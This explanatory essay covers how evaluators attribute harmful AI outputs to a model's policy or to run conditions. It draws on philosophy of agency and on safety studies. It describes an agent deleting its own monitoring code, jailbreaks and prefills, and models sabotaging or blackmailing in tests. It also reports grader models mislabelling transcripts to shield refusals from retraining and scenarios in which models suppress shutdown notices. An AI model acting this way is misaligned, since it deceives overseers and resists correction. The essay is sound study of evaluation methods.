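# Attributing harmful AI outputs to the model's policy or to the conditions it ran under

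## What it means to attribute a harmful output

In AI evaluation, attributing a harmful output means deciding what it shows about the model that produced it. A language model may write malicious code or give dangerous advice because it tends to do so in many situations, or because of something particular to one run. Evaluators can rarely tell which from the output alone. The problem has become more pressing with the spread of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a file system or an email account, because their outputs are actions as well as text.

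*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), opens with a case in which an agent that maintains software inside an AI company deletes the code that monitors its own actions. At least four explanations fit. The agent may have a general disposition to remove oversight whenever it can. Someone may have attacked it, for example by planting an instruction in a file it read. It may have misread the situation, treating the monitoring code as unnecessary because its task was to reduce delay and that code was slowing the program down. Or a faulty tool may have returned the contents of the wrong file under the right name. The agent deletes the same code in all four cases. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such incidents, treats behaviour alone as insufficient to establish bad intent, because confusion can produce the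 same action.

### From context to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes its whole context (the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any files or tool results, its own earlier replies) as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again for the next one. An unlikely draw near the start can make the rest of the answer very different from most answers to the same prompt, so the model can refuse in one run and comply in another on identical input.

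Training sets the model's numerical weights, which determine its policy, a fixed mapping from everything the model receives to the probabilities of its possible outputs. The conditions of a run are everything around the model during that run, including the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools, the sampling settings, the software and the hardware.

A model's propensity is how readily it behaves in a given way across a stated range of situations, as opposed to whether it can. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws the same contrast between capability evaluations, which test what models can do, and alignment evaluations, which must find out whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. AISI considers alignment evaluation a much harder scientific problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the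 EU's code of practice for AI also has providers examine propensities as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

Attackers manipulate the context. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn and that the model then continues. Because the model computes each token from the whole context, a few words of apparent agreement at the start of its turn can make it likely to keep agreeing. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions, also enters the context and shapes what comes after it.

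### How widely, and for what reasons

Asking whether the model or the conditions caused a harm is problematic because every output comes from the policy given some input. When someone writes a jailbreak prompt, the model's weights still produce the answer, and another model might have refused. A model also always acts under some conditions, whether it behaves well or badly. A serving fault that corrupts the computation itself is a partial exception, because the text then comes from probabilities that the trained weights would not have given. A corrupted tool result is not an exception, because the policy received it and responded to it. Attributing a harm to the conditions therefore cannot mean that the model had no part in it. Philosophers face a related problem when they ask which acts under pressure are a person's own.

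It is better to ask how widely the behaviour appears across inputs, and why. To describe how widely it appears, let $H(x)$ be the probability that a model produces a harmful output on input $x$, with the sampling settings held fixed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for any behaviour that an output either shows or does not show, and calls it the elicitation probability of a query. The direct way to estimate it is to run the same input many times and count the harmful outputs. A single harmful output proves only that $H(x)$ is above zero for that input. A single refusal does not show that $H(x)$ is zero, since Jones and colleagues found small but non-zero probabilities for many queries, including jailbreaks that the model refuses on most attempts.

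Attribution turns on comparing averages of $H(x)$ over different populations of inputs:

$$\bar H_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ordinary use}}[H(x)], \qquad \bar H_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{attacks}}[H(x)].$$

Suppose two models, A and B, each produce harmful output on 80% of attack inputs. In ordinary use, A never does and B does 5% of the time. A red team (testers who play the attacker) tries 100 attacks on each model and sees about 80 harmful outputs from each. More attacks will not help the team tell A from B, because the results are equally likely from either model. A single harmful output in ordinary use would identify the model as B, since A never produces one there. But evaluators need enough ordinary runs to see one, because B produces no harmful output in 20 runs about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$) and in 100 runs about 0.6% of the time.

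Now let each model handle a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is an attack.

| Inputs | Harmful outputs from A | Harmful outputs from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks | 800 | 800 |
| 999,000 ordinary inputs | 0 | 49,950 |
| Total | 800 | 50,750 |

A filter that stopped every attack would eliminate all of A's harmful outputs but less than 2% of B's, even though the two models received the same red-team score. The share of harm that comes from attacks also depends on users as well as the model. If half of the million inputs were attacks, B would produce 425,000 harmful outputs, 400,000 of them from attacks, without any change to B itself. Developers therefore cannot infer a propensity from that share.

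A's value of exactly zero is an idealisation. If $H(x)$ were one in a million for every ordinary input, a test of a thousand inputs would almost certainly produce no harmful outputs, but a million inputs would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues call this probability aggregate risk, $1 - \prod_i (1 - H(x_i))$. It grows with the number of inputs, so a failure too rare for any test to catch can still occur in deployment.

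B's 5% failure rate might mean that it fails one time in twenty on every input, or every time on one input in twenty. Jones and colleagues' measure, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, separates these cases. With the threshold at one half, B scores zero if its failures are spread evenly across inputs and 5% if they are concentrated on one input in twenty. If they are concentrated, an evaluator can look for what the bad inputs have in common. Comparing inputs will reveal nothing if the failures are spread evenly, because chance determines which runs fail.

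Much of the published evidence comes from scenarios that researchers build to tempt a model to misbehave, rather than from ordinary use or attacks. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, ran the company's Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. That figure is an average of $H(x)$ over those scenarios, not the rate at which Gemini sabotages its users' work. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges more generally that when researchers find a behaviour by searching for it, its prevalence "in the wild" stays unclear.

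The second half of the question, about reasons, matters because the same rate can have several explanations that predict different behavior in other situations. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may have a weaker propensity for self-preservation, or it may be less inclined in general to interfere with processes that humans have set up. Shutdown tests might not distinguish these explanations, but the two predict different behavior when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure.

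Järviniemi and colleagues' other example, which applies directly to attacks, is a setup that researchers adjust until a model resists shutdown. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or the setup may have exploited a weakness that would let a suitably crafted environment elicit any behaviour. They propose varying whether the model is under threat and checking whether its resistance changes. In terms of $H(x)$, evidence about reasons comes from seeing which changes to $x$ affect the probability. AISI likewise considers ambiguity a reasonable explanation if clarifying the instructions stops the behaviour, and says that an increase when the agent's goals conflict with its operators' goals is more likely to indicate broader misalignment.

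Evaluators may be unable to establish either part of an attribution. After an agent took real-world action during a controlled evaluation, AISI could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts, or to what extent the agent had believed the situation was fictional.

### Misalignment and mistake

The main distinction among reasons for a bad action is between misalignment and mistake. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) defined both terms in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* restates the definitions for investigators. A bad action is misalignment if the system "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways", and a mistake if the system "caused harm without realizing it".

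The post's restatement differs from Shah and colleagues' version only in judging the action against the user's intent instead of the developer's. The two can conflict. If a user asks an agent to hide a payment from investors, an agent that knowingly hides it follows the user's intent but may well violate the developer's. To cover both versions, we can refer to the intent of the system's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. Misalignment is then harmful action that the system takes even though it represents the action as against its principals' intent, and a mistake is harmful action that it takes without representing it as harmful or unwanted.

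Shah and colleagues explain what "knew" could mean for a language model by distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic reasons. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The model need not be able to put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small classifier) to detect it in the model's internal activations. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. In their example, an assistant tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact that the assistant never received.

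This is a very wide notion of knowledge, as the paper acknowledges. Under it, a learned bias against some loan applicants counts as misalignment, and so does sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. If training rewarded speed and took no account of logging, then the agent's misreading has an intrinsic cause that its designers would not endorse. Deleting the monitoring code then arguably counts as misalignment too, which is awkward because nothing in the agent aimed at escaping oversight. The forensics post draws a narrower distinction, between intentional harm and unintentional harm from a lack of capability, which seems more useful for deciding what to do about a particular agent. But the wide notion makes it possible to assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, whereas finding mistakes also requires examining the deployment.

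Usage varies beyond these two documents. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies "misalignment" to any divergence from what developers or users intended, including advice to walk to a car wash. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour they measure "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from human ones, and their observations often permit other explanations.

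### How developers divide their reports

Developers also sort harm by whether a human set out to cause it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 limits its scope to threats "caused largely by model actions" and excludes those in which intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role. Its threat model covers mistakes as well as misalignment. It includes models that pursue dangerous goals persistently, models that do so only in some situations, and models that make innocent errors where the stakes are high. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within a single set of experiments. It uses "harmful compliance" for cases where the model follows a user's harmful request, and "agentic misalignment" for cases where the model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions.

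Anthropic also distinguishes two kinds of misalignment by how broadly they appear. Coherent misaligned goals would guide a model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. In context-dependent misalignment, a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow subset of interactions and neither furthers nor hides it elsewhere. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 has dangerous coherent goals. It says its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker and depends more on exactly which scenarios it tested. The arithmetic above would lead us to expect this, since a goal that appears on few inputs barely changes an average, and testers who never sample those inputs will not see it.

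Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help steal its own weights. The planted instruction in the opening example is also hard to classify. The person who gave the agent its task meant no harm, so it is not misuse by the user, and the agent may have mistaken the instruction for a legitimate one.

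### Why the answer matters

The explanation for the deleted code affects both who is responsible for the damage and how to prevent it from happening again. If the agent thought the code was unneeded, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a simple filter, one that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them, should be enough. An agent that intends to subvert oversight will find a way around the filter, so Shah and colleagues would improve oversight in training and also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. If an outsider planted the instruction, the developer needs to make the model resist such instructions and to control what enters its context. If a faulty tool gave the agent the wrong file, engineers have to fix the tool, because retraining the model would leave the cause in place. When they run the agent again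 with the tool working, the deletion should not recur.

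## When philosophers count an act as the agent's own

People sometimes do things on purpose that do not seem fully their own. A person with an addiction may plan for days how to get a drug, take it intentionally, and wish throughout that they were doing something else. Philosophers use such cases to work out when an act reflects on the person who performed it. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, describe one influential family of answers, which Susan Wolf named the Real Self View. On these theories, an act is a person's own if a privileged part of their psychology ultimately governs it, though the theories differ on which part that is.

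### Desires and values

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out his version in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) later included in the collection *Free Will*. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. People can also have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them. He calls this a second-order volition, and thinks that only beings with such volitions are persons.

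Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he acts on a desire of his own, but because he opposes that desire, he can meaningfully claim that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions, which means he does not care which of his desires moves him, though he may deliberate skilfully about how to get the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

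Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug, even though he could not have refrained. The addiction would have produced the act in any case, but he also takes the drug because he wants his desire for it to move him. In Frankfurt's earlier counterexamples, as Greenspan describes them, someone similarly acts for their own reasons while, unknown to them, other causes would have had the same effect anyway. If this is right, an act can be inevitable and still be the agent's own.

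Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. Someone who does not care which first-order desire wins might not care which second-order desire wins either, and adding a third order repeats the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this, replying that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson found this arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go any higher. If the commitment is what matters, he thought, the hierarchy of desires is secondary at best.

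For Watson, whether an act is the agent's own depends on what the agent values. To value something is to think it good, and people can intensely want things they don't think good at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing the injury as even a small benefit to weigh against the costs. Watson says a person's valuational system consists of the considerations that lead them to judge what is best overall, and their motivational system consists of the considerations that move them to act. An act is unfree when the motivational system prevents the person from doing what they most value. On this account, a kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement about stealing, whatever causes the desire.

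It can be hard to tell what someone values. Watson suggests looking at the principles and ends they would defend in a cool moment, without deceiving themselves. Moral language alone is not enough, since a person raised to be averse to divorce may call it wicked while seeing no reason to stay married. Desires can also temporarily affect judgement. Someone who is drunk may sincerely call a plan excellent and regret it the next morning.

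A further objection, from *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, is that Watson needs to give a reason to trust our values over our desires, and that without one he has only moved Frankfurt's regress from desires to values. The objection seems fair against any claim that values are the more rational part of a person, but it matters less if the aim is only to predict what someone will do once they are sober, rested and out of danger.

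### Sanity, and acts against one's own judgement

Frankfurt and Watson both look at how a person's mind is organised at the time of the act, and give little weight to how it came to be that way. Wolf (1987) attacks this in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* with the case of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up taking his father as a model, and as an adult he sends people to torture chambers on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he firmly answers yes. His desires govern his acts and his deepest values govern his desires, so the Real Self View counts him as responsible. Wolf thinks it doubtful that he is, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She adds a condition of sanity, which she defines as the ability to know the difference between right and wrong.

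Wolf assumed that most people would share her intuition. Faraci and Shoemaker tested it on students at Bowling Green State University, who rated a dictator's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. When the description left out his childhood, the average was 5.8. When it included JoJo's upbringing and isolation from the outside world, the average fell to 4.77, above the scale's midpoint of "somewhat blameworthy". The students apparently treated the upbringing as a reason to blame him less, but not as a full excuse. Their answers count against resting the sanity condition on what everyone supposedly finds obvious, though they don't settle whether he deserves blame.

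Other philosophers doubt that the reflective part of a person should be privileged. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, discusses Huckleberry Finn, who has helped his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huckleberry believes that this is stealing, resolves to turn Jim in, and finds that he can't. He considers himself weak-willed, but Arpaly considers him a good boy with bad moral theories. On this reading, weeks of talking with Jim have led Huckleberry to perceive him as a person like himself, so his reluctance is a response to what makes helping Jim right, although he never recognises it as a moral reason. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support this picture of Huckleberry, but Arpaly's argument requires only that such a boy is possible.

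Arpaly evaluates an act by the reasons the agent is responding to. She borrows Immanuel Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is profitable. He does the right thing only by accident, because what makes it right plays no part in why he does it. Harmful acts also differ in what motivates them. Suppose Jeanne hurts Joseph by telling him to shut up. If she comes from a place where nobody minds the phrase, the harm is accidental. If she is venting after a long day without caring how he feels, she shows a lack of good will. If she enjoys hurting him, she shows ill will and is more to blame.

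Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, turned this approach into a rival theory. On their view, praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an act fit with the rest of the personality, that is, how deep they are and how little they conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Conscious endorsement has no special status. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* goes further and recommends that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will stop talking about real selves. Even *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, which defends a theory of this kind, admits that the standard versions wrongly hold some people responsible and wrongly excuse others.

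### Weakness, compulsion, duress and manipulation

Someone who acts badly under pressure may be weak-willed, compelled, threatened or manipulated, and these conditions do not all excuse the act to the same degree or for the same reason.

A weak-willed person acts against their own judgement about what is best. Much of the modern debate starts from Donald Davidson's account. As Tenenbaum explains it, Davidson's weak-willed agent judges that one act is better all things considered, but also judges outright that the other is better. The conflict between those judgements makes acting on the outright one irrational. *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) offers a variant in which a person makes two best judgements at once and acts on the less comprehensive one. In one of Arpaly's examples, Mary has promised to return a friend's book and knows that keeping it will cause distress, but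 she stays at home instead of going to the post office because it is freezing outside. Her weakness excuses her very little. She saw the reasons for going, and we can judge how much she cares about her promise by how little they moved her.

Compulsion excuses much more than weakness does. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, whom Watson quotes, held that a kleptomaniac steals no matter what he has resolved to do, so his deliberation makes no difference. But both weakness and compulsion involve a gap between what a person values and what they do. Watson concedes in a footnote to *Free Agency* that his distinction cannot by itself separate the two, and that a fuller account would have to explain what the strength of a desire is. One practical approach is to ask what would have changed the outcome. Mary would presumably have gone out for a large enough reward, whereas Ayer's kleptomaniac would have stolen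 anyway.

Duress works differently. If a robber points a gun at a bank clerk and she hands over the money, most people would hold her less responsible than if there had been no gun, as Baer, Kaufman and Baumeister observe of such threats. Slobogin's *An End to Insanity* lists duress among the excuses that criminal law recognises. Yet the clerk still acts from her real self. She values her life above the bank's money, acts on that judgement, and would probably endorse the choice afterwards. She is excused because the robber made her other option so bad. We also learn little about her from the act, because almost anyone would have done the same.

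Manipulation changes what a person wants or values, so afterwards their actions seem to fit their values. Frankfurt imagines that someone has deliberately turned another person into a willing addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible, as when two people, unaware of each other, flick separate switches that would each have turned on the same light. Watson is less comfortable with this view in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he points out that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might well have exactly the desires they want to have. He concludes that brainwashing needs a different treatment from compulsion. If manipulation excuses a person, it does so because of how their values came about, which an account of the present structure of those values leaves out.

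Deception is a separate case. A nurse who injects poison from a mislabelled vial has the same values as before and is wrong only about what the vial contains. Her act is what investigators of AI incidents call a mistake.

An excuse may also rule out one kind of judgement but not another. Watson later distinguished two faces of responsibility, which Faraci and Shoemaker summarise. Attributability concerns what an act discloses about the agent, such as a fault in their character or aims. Accountability concerns whether others may demand good will from the agent and respond with resentment or indignation when the agent fails to show it. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses what he most values, but it may be unfair to hold him to standards he cannot grasp. Some philosophers also distinguish answerability, which is whether it makes sense to ask someone for their reasons for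 the act.

An evaluator examining a harmful output is asking about attributability. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the output shows about the model, and doesn't need to resent it. Watson describes how the philosopher Peter Strawson contrasted resentment and gratitude with an "objective" attitude, which focuses on treatment and consequences. An engineer takes this attitude towards a faulty machine, and evaluators can take it towards a model without deciding whether the model deserves blame. Who owes compensation for the damage is a legal question.

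### Masks

Packing paper can keep a glass from breaking when someone drops the box, but the glass is still fragile because it would break without the paper. Philosophers say that the paper masks the glass's disposition to break, and they conclude that a thing can keep a disposition that does not show even when its usual trigger occurs. An outside factor can also mimic a disposition that a thing lacks. If someone wires a steel plate to an explosive charge that goes off at a tap, the plate will fly apart when tapped, although steel is not fragile.

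The idea supports two opposite descriptions of a jailbreak. Training may have hidden a model's harmful disposition under a habit of refusing, which the jailbreak removes. Or the model may be disposed to refuse, and the jailbreak keeps that disposition from showing. Both descriptions fit a model that refuses a plain request and complies with a disguised one, so we cannot use the difference between $\bar H_{\text{use}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{attack}}$ to decide between them.

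The comparison with packing suits some safeguards better than others. A filter that blocks harmful outputs sits outside the model, as the paper sits outside the glass, and switching it off reveals what the model was already writing. Safety training changes the model's weights, which is more like toughening the glass. Toughened glass is less fragile, even if a blow on the edge can still shatter it. It therefore seems wrong to assume that what a model did before safety training shows what it is really like.

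The two descriptions of a jailbreak are different hypotheses if they make different predictions. If jailbreaks uncover a standing harmful disposition, unrelated ways of weakening refusal should bring out the same kind of harm, including harm the attacker never requested. If a jailbreak only suppresses refusal or misleads the model about its situation, the harm should closely match what the attacker requested and stop once the attack is no longer in the context.

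Third, refusal may hide a general readiness to do whatever the prompt asks. The model would then be more like Jeanne when she is venting than Jeanne when she enjoys hurting people, because it responds too little to the reasons against helping but does not seek harm. That propensity is still dangerous in a model that many strangers can use, but a developer would not expect it to produce sabotage that nobody asked for. A model that refuses dangerous requests only because of their wording is like Arpaly's grocer. Such a model does the right thing by accident, and a paraphrase may be enough to change what it does.

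Intuition is a poor guide to which behaviour is the agent's own. An Oxford University Press blog post (2015) describes a study by Newman, Knobe and Bloom in which people's own moral views appeared to determine whether they located a man's true self in his feelings. People who already think AI systems are dangerous may similarly be inclined to see a jailbroken answer as the model's real behaviour, while people who like the model may see the same answer as something done to it.

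Talk of masks assumes a stable disposition that can be masked. Situationists, who draw on experiments in social psychology, doubt that broad traits such as honesty or kindness explain much of what people do. They point out that small circumstances, such as being in a hurry, can greatly change how often people stop to help a stranger. If they are right, a person's character may be largely a summary of the situations in which others have seen them. A common reply is that people still have stable, narrower traits, so someone may reliably tell the truth to friends but also reliably cheat on expenses.

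For a language model this doubt takes a more precise form. Because the policy is fixed, $H(x)$ has a definite value for every input under given sampling settings, and in that thin sense a model's dispositions are more stable than any person's. But there may be no short description, such as "honest" or "power-seeking", that predicts $H(x)$ on inputs nobody has tried. Context-dependent misalignment, as Anthropic calls it, would be a local trait, which the situationist's argument does not rule out. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can put the same model in the same situation many times without it remembering earlier attempts.

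### Which thing would be the agent?

Every account above starts with an agent and describes when an act is that agent's own. Who the agent is is rarely in doubt when a human acts, but with a language model, the agent could be the weights, the persona the model presents, or a single run.

The weights are an obvious candidate for the agent because they last from one run to the next, determine the policy, and are what a developer trains, releases or withdraws. But the same weights can produce a pacifist's speech and a warlord's reply, and arguments for either side. Watson accepted that a person might judge the world from several standpoints, but he suspected that a deep enough division would leave the person with no standpoint at all. By that measure, the weights might have no values, even though everything the model writes depends on them.

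One response is to treat what a model writes as role-play. During its first stage of training, a network learns to continue text by and about many sorts of people. Later training makes it present one character by default, the helpful assistant. When the assistant writes that it wants something, the want belongs to the character, roughly as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. Anthropic's persona selection model is a related view, in which the context selects among patterns of behaviour the model has learned. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer in a criminal's voice would then be evidence of how easily a prompt can replace the assistant with another character, but would reveal little about the assistant's values.

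That is informative, but it should not be used to excuse every harmful output. A company that deploys the assistant also deploys every other persona that the weights can produce, and a user who follows dangerous advice is no safer because a different character gave it. The assistant's persona also may not account for everything that happens while it is answering. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that factors in the underlying model may guide the text without the assistant character being aware of them. So if Claude, Anthropic's model, blackmails someone in a test, it is unclear how much investigators can infer about whether the character is unethical in general.

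The philosophers' distinctions are easiest to apply to a single run, which has one context, often one goal, and a chain of thought in which a judgement can appear before the act that contradicts it. But the next run usually begins without any memory of the last. Two runs on the same input can also differ by chance alone, so a propensity cannot belong to either of them. When deciding what a harmful output shows about future outputs, it seems best to attribute the output to the policy, because every later run and persona will come from it. Descriptions of a persona are useful to the extent that they help predict the policy's outputs.

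Some human excuses apply to models better than others. A model that writes that a request breaks its rules, and then fulfils it, at least outwardly resembles a case of weakness of will. Answer thrashing, in which a model reasons to one answer but keeps writing another, looks more like compulsion. Duress applies poorly. When a prompt threatens a model with shutdown and the model sabotages its operators, the threat explains the sabotage but does not excuse it in the way that a gunman's threat excuses a bank clerk who hands over money. We excuse the clerk because we think nobody should have to die for a bank's money. Developers do not accept that a model may resort to sabotage to avoid shutdown, and they specifically want to find out how it responds to such threats.

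An attacker can manipulate a model in several ways. Retraining the weights to produce harm is like brainwashing, because the change carries over to every later run. A jailbreak is closer to deceiving a person or getting them drunk for an evening, since it alters only the context. The policy stays the same, and the next user starts with a clean context. Watson's remarks about alcohol help in interpreting what a model writes under a jailbreak. It may write that the harmful request is perfectly reasonable, but a judgement that appears only while the attack is in the context is weak evidence of what the model favours elsewhere.

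*If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits a more basic worry to Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. A model might have a belief at one token position and lack it at another. One circuit (a group of connected components inside the network) might drive an action while a different circuit represents the same action as bad. It would then be unclear whether "the model" approved of what it did.

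This resembles the case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose craving moves him while he sides against it, but nothing yet makes the circuit's disapproval the model's own. The circuit may be just another competing influence, which is the objection Watson raised to second-order volitions. Watson also offers a partial remedy. He held that if a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, we would have reason to deny that it was their evaluation. Researchers could apply the same standard by checking whether representing an action as bad ever makes the model less likely to take it. If it never does, the circuit may only be classifying text about wrongdoing.

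This affects how useful the definition of misalignment is to an investigator. An agent that deletes monitoring code might represent the deletion as something its principals would oppose, and so meet the definition, without that representation influencing any of its actions. Knowing about the representation would then be little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

None of this requires settling whether models are conscious. Watson's standard concerns how an evaluation affects behaviour, and Arpaly holds that people can act for moral reasons without being aware of them. It is harder to say whether resenting a model could ever be fair, but that is a question about accountability.

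*If we had a misalignment warning shot* answers Lindsey's worry with a less demanding definition of "motivation". It defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. It likens this to the intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when that helps to predict it. Calling an agent lazy, for instance, would mean claiming that "it avoids tedious work" predicts how its behaviour changes as tasks get longer or shorter. That claim could be true even if no single circuit contained the laziness, and even if some circuit represented the shortcuts as bad.

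The definition gives investigators something to test, but they may not find a motive. If a model's harmful outputs depend on many unrelated details of wording, no simple factor will predict them. Several motives may also fit everything observed so far, as in the shutdown tests that Järviniemi and colleagues discuss.

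## Experiments that change the model's situation

When two motives could explain the same behaviour, investigators can tell them apart by changing the situation so that each motive would lead to a different action. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes the slow code that monitors it, either to escape oversight or to make the program faster. If it is trying to escape oversight, it should leave equally slow code alone when that code only counts page views. If it is trying to make the program faster, it should delete the page counter too, but leave the monitoring code alone when that code runs quickly.

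Lynch and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on models that grade other models. Each grader read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and had to label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the grader that the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. In another version, they told the grader that the developer would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", so a wrong label no longer protected the refusal from being trained out. The rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3% respectively.

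The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the stated consequence must account for most of the mislabelling. Reversing the sentence is a better control than deleting it, because the prompt still discusses training and stays about the same length. But the experiment doesn't show why the consequence matters. Some graders wrote that they wanted future models to keep refusing harmful requests, while one wrote that the prompt was an attempt to manipulate its own training. The researchers had also chosen transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other companies' models mislabelled far less often, but they might mislabel more if the label threatened something they tend to defend.

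### AISI's propensity study

Järviniemi and colleagues applied the same idea systematically, following a preregistered plan. They built 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that sorts workplace messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can block a security alert about AI. In a third, a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself and can recommend deployment even though the copies cheated on their tasks. Other language models judged each run against a written description of the behaviour being tested. The study covers 23 models and 628,653 runs.

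The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are strategic, meaning they change how much an agent with its own goals would gain by misbehaving. This category comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. The thesis makes no prediction about the other six factors. The researchers admit that the division is a judgement call.

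| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the humans' goals conflict with the model's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
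| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Name of the tag that encloses its reasoning |

For each run, the researchers chose every factor's value at random and independently of the others, except in a few cases where a factor did not fit a setting. As a result, runs with and without a goal conflict are alike, on average, in everything except the conflict.

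They measured the effect of each factor as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs with a goal conflict and in 10% of runs without one. The odds ratio is then

$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.10/0.90} = \frac{0.25}{0.111} = 2.25,$$

or 2.25 to 1. For rare behaviour the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, and it pulls away from that ratio as the behaviour becomes common. The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points, since a rise from 1% to 5% is much more striking than a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are differences of four points, but the odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2.

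The statistical model, a logistic regression, gives each factor its own contribution to the odds:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\right)}.$$

The term $b$ sets the baseline for a given model and setting, and $c_i(F_i)$ is what the current value of factor $i$ adds to the log odds. Changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same number whatever the other eleven are. This simplifies the analysis but might hide the pattern that worries people most. A scheming agent might misbehave only if it has a conflicting goal and also believes that nobody will review its actions. An analysis with separate terms for conflict and oversight would average the effect of that combination with many harmless runs and show two modest effects.

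A model may resist shutdown because it tends to preserve itself, or because it has poor adversarial robustness, meaning that a crafted scenario can push it into almost any behaviour. Researchers cannot tell from the absolute rate of resistance which explanation is right, so Järviniemi and colleagues focus on relative effects. If the model tends to preserve itself, removing the threat to it should make it interfere less with people's plans across many different settings. If it merely lacks robustness, removing the threat should have no more effect than other edits of similar size.

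The same approach applies to a newly trained model that rarely interferes with shutdown. Its developer could test whether it interferes even less when interference cannot change the outcome. A drop would be direct evidence about self-preservation.

### What moved the models

Across the models, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation in behaviour, and non-strategic factors accounted for the rest. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The researchers calculated this share by comparing how well different versions of the regression fitted the data. Suppose that adding only the strategic factors improves the fit by 50 units, adding only the non-strategic ones improves it by 40, and adding all twelve improves it by 80. The strategic factors contribute 50 units if they are added first and 40 (80 minus 40) if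 they are added second. The average is 45 out of 80, or about 56%.

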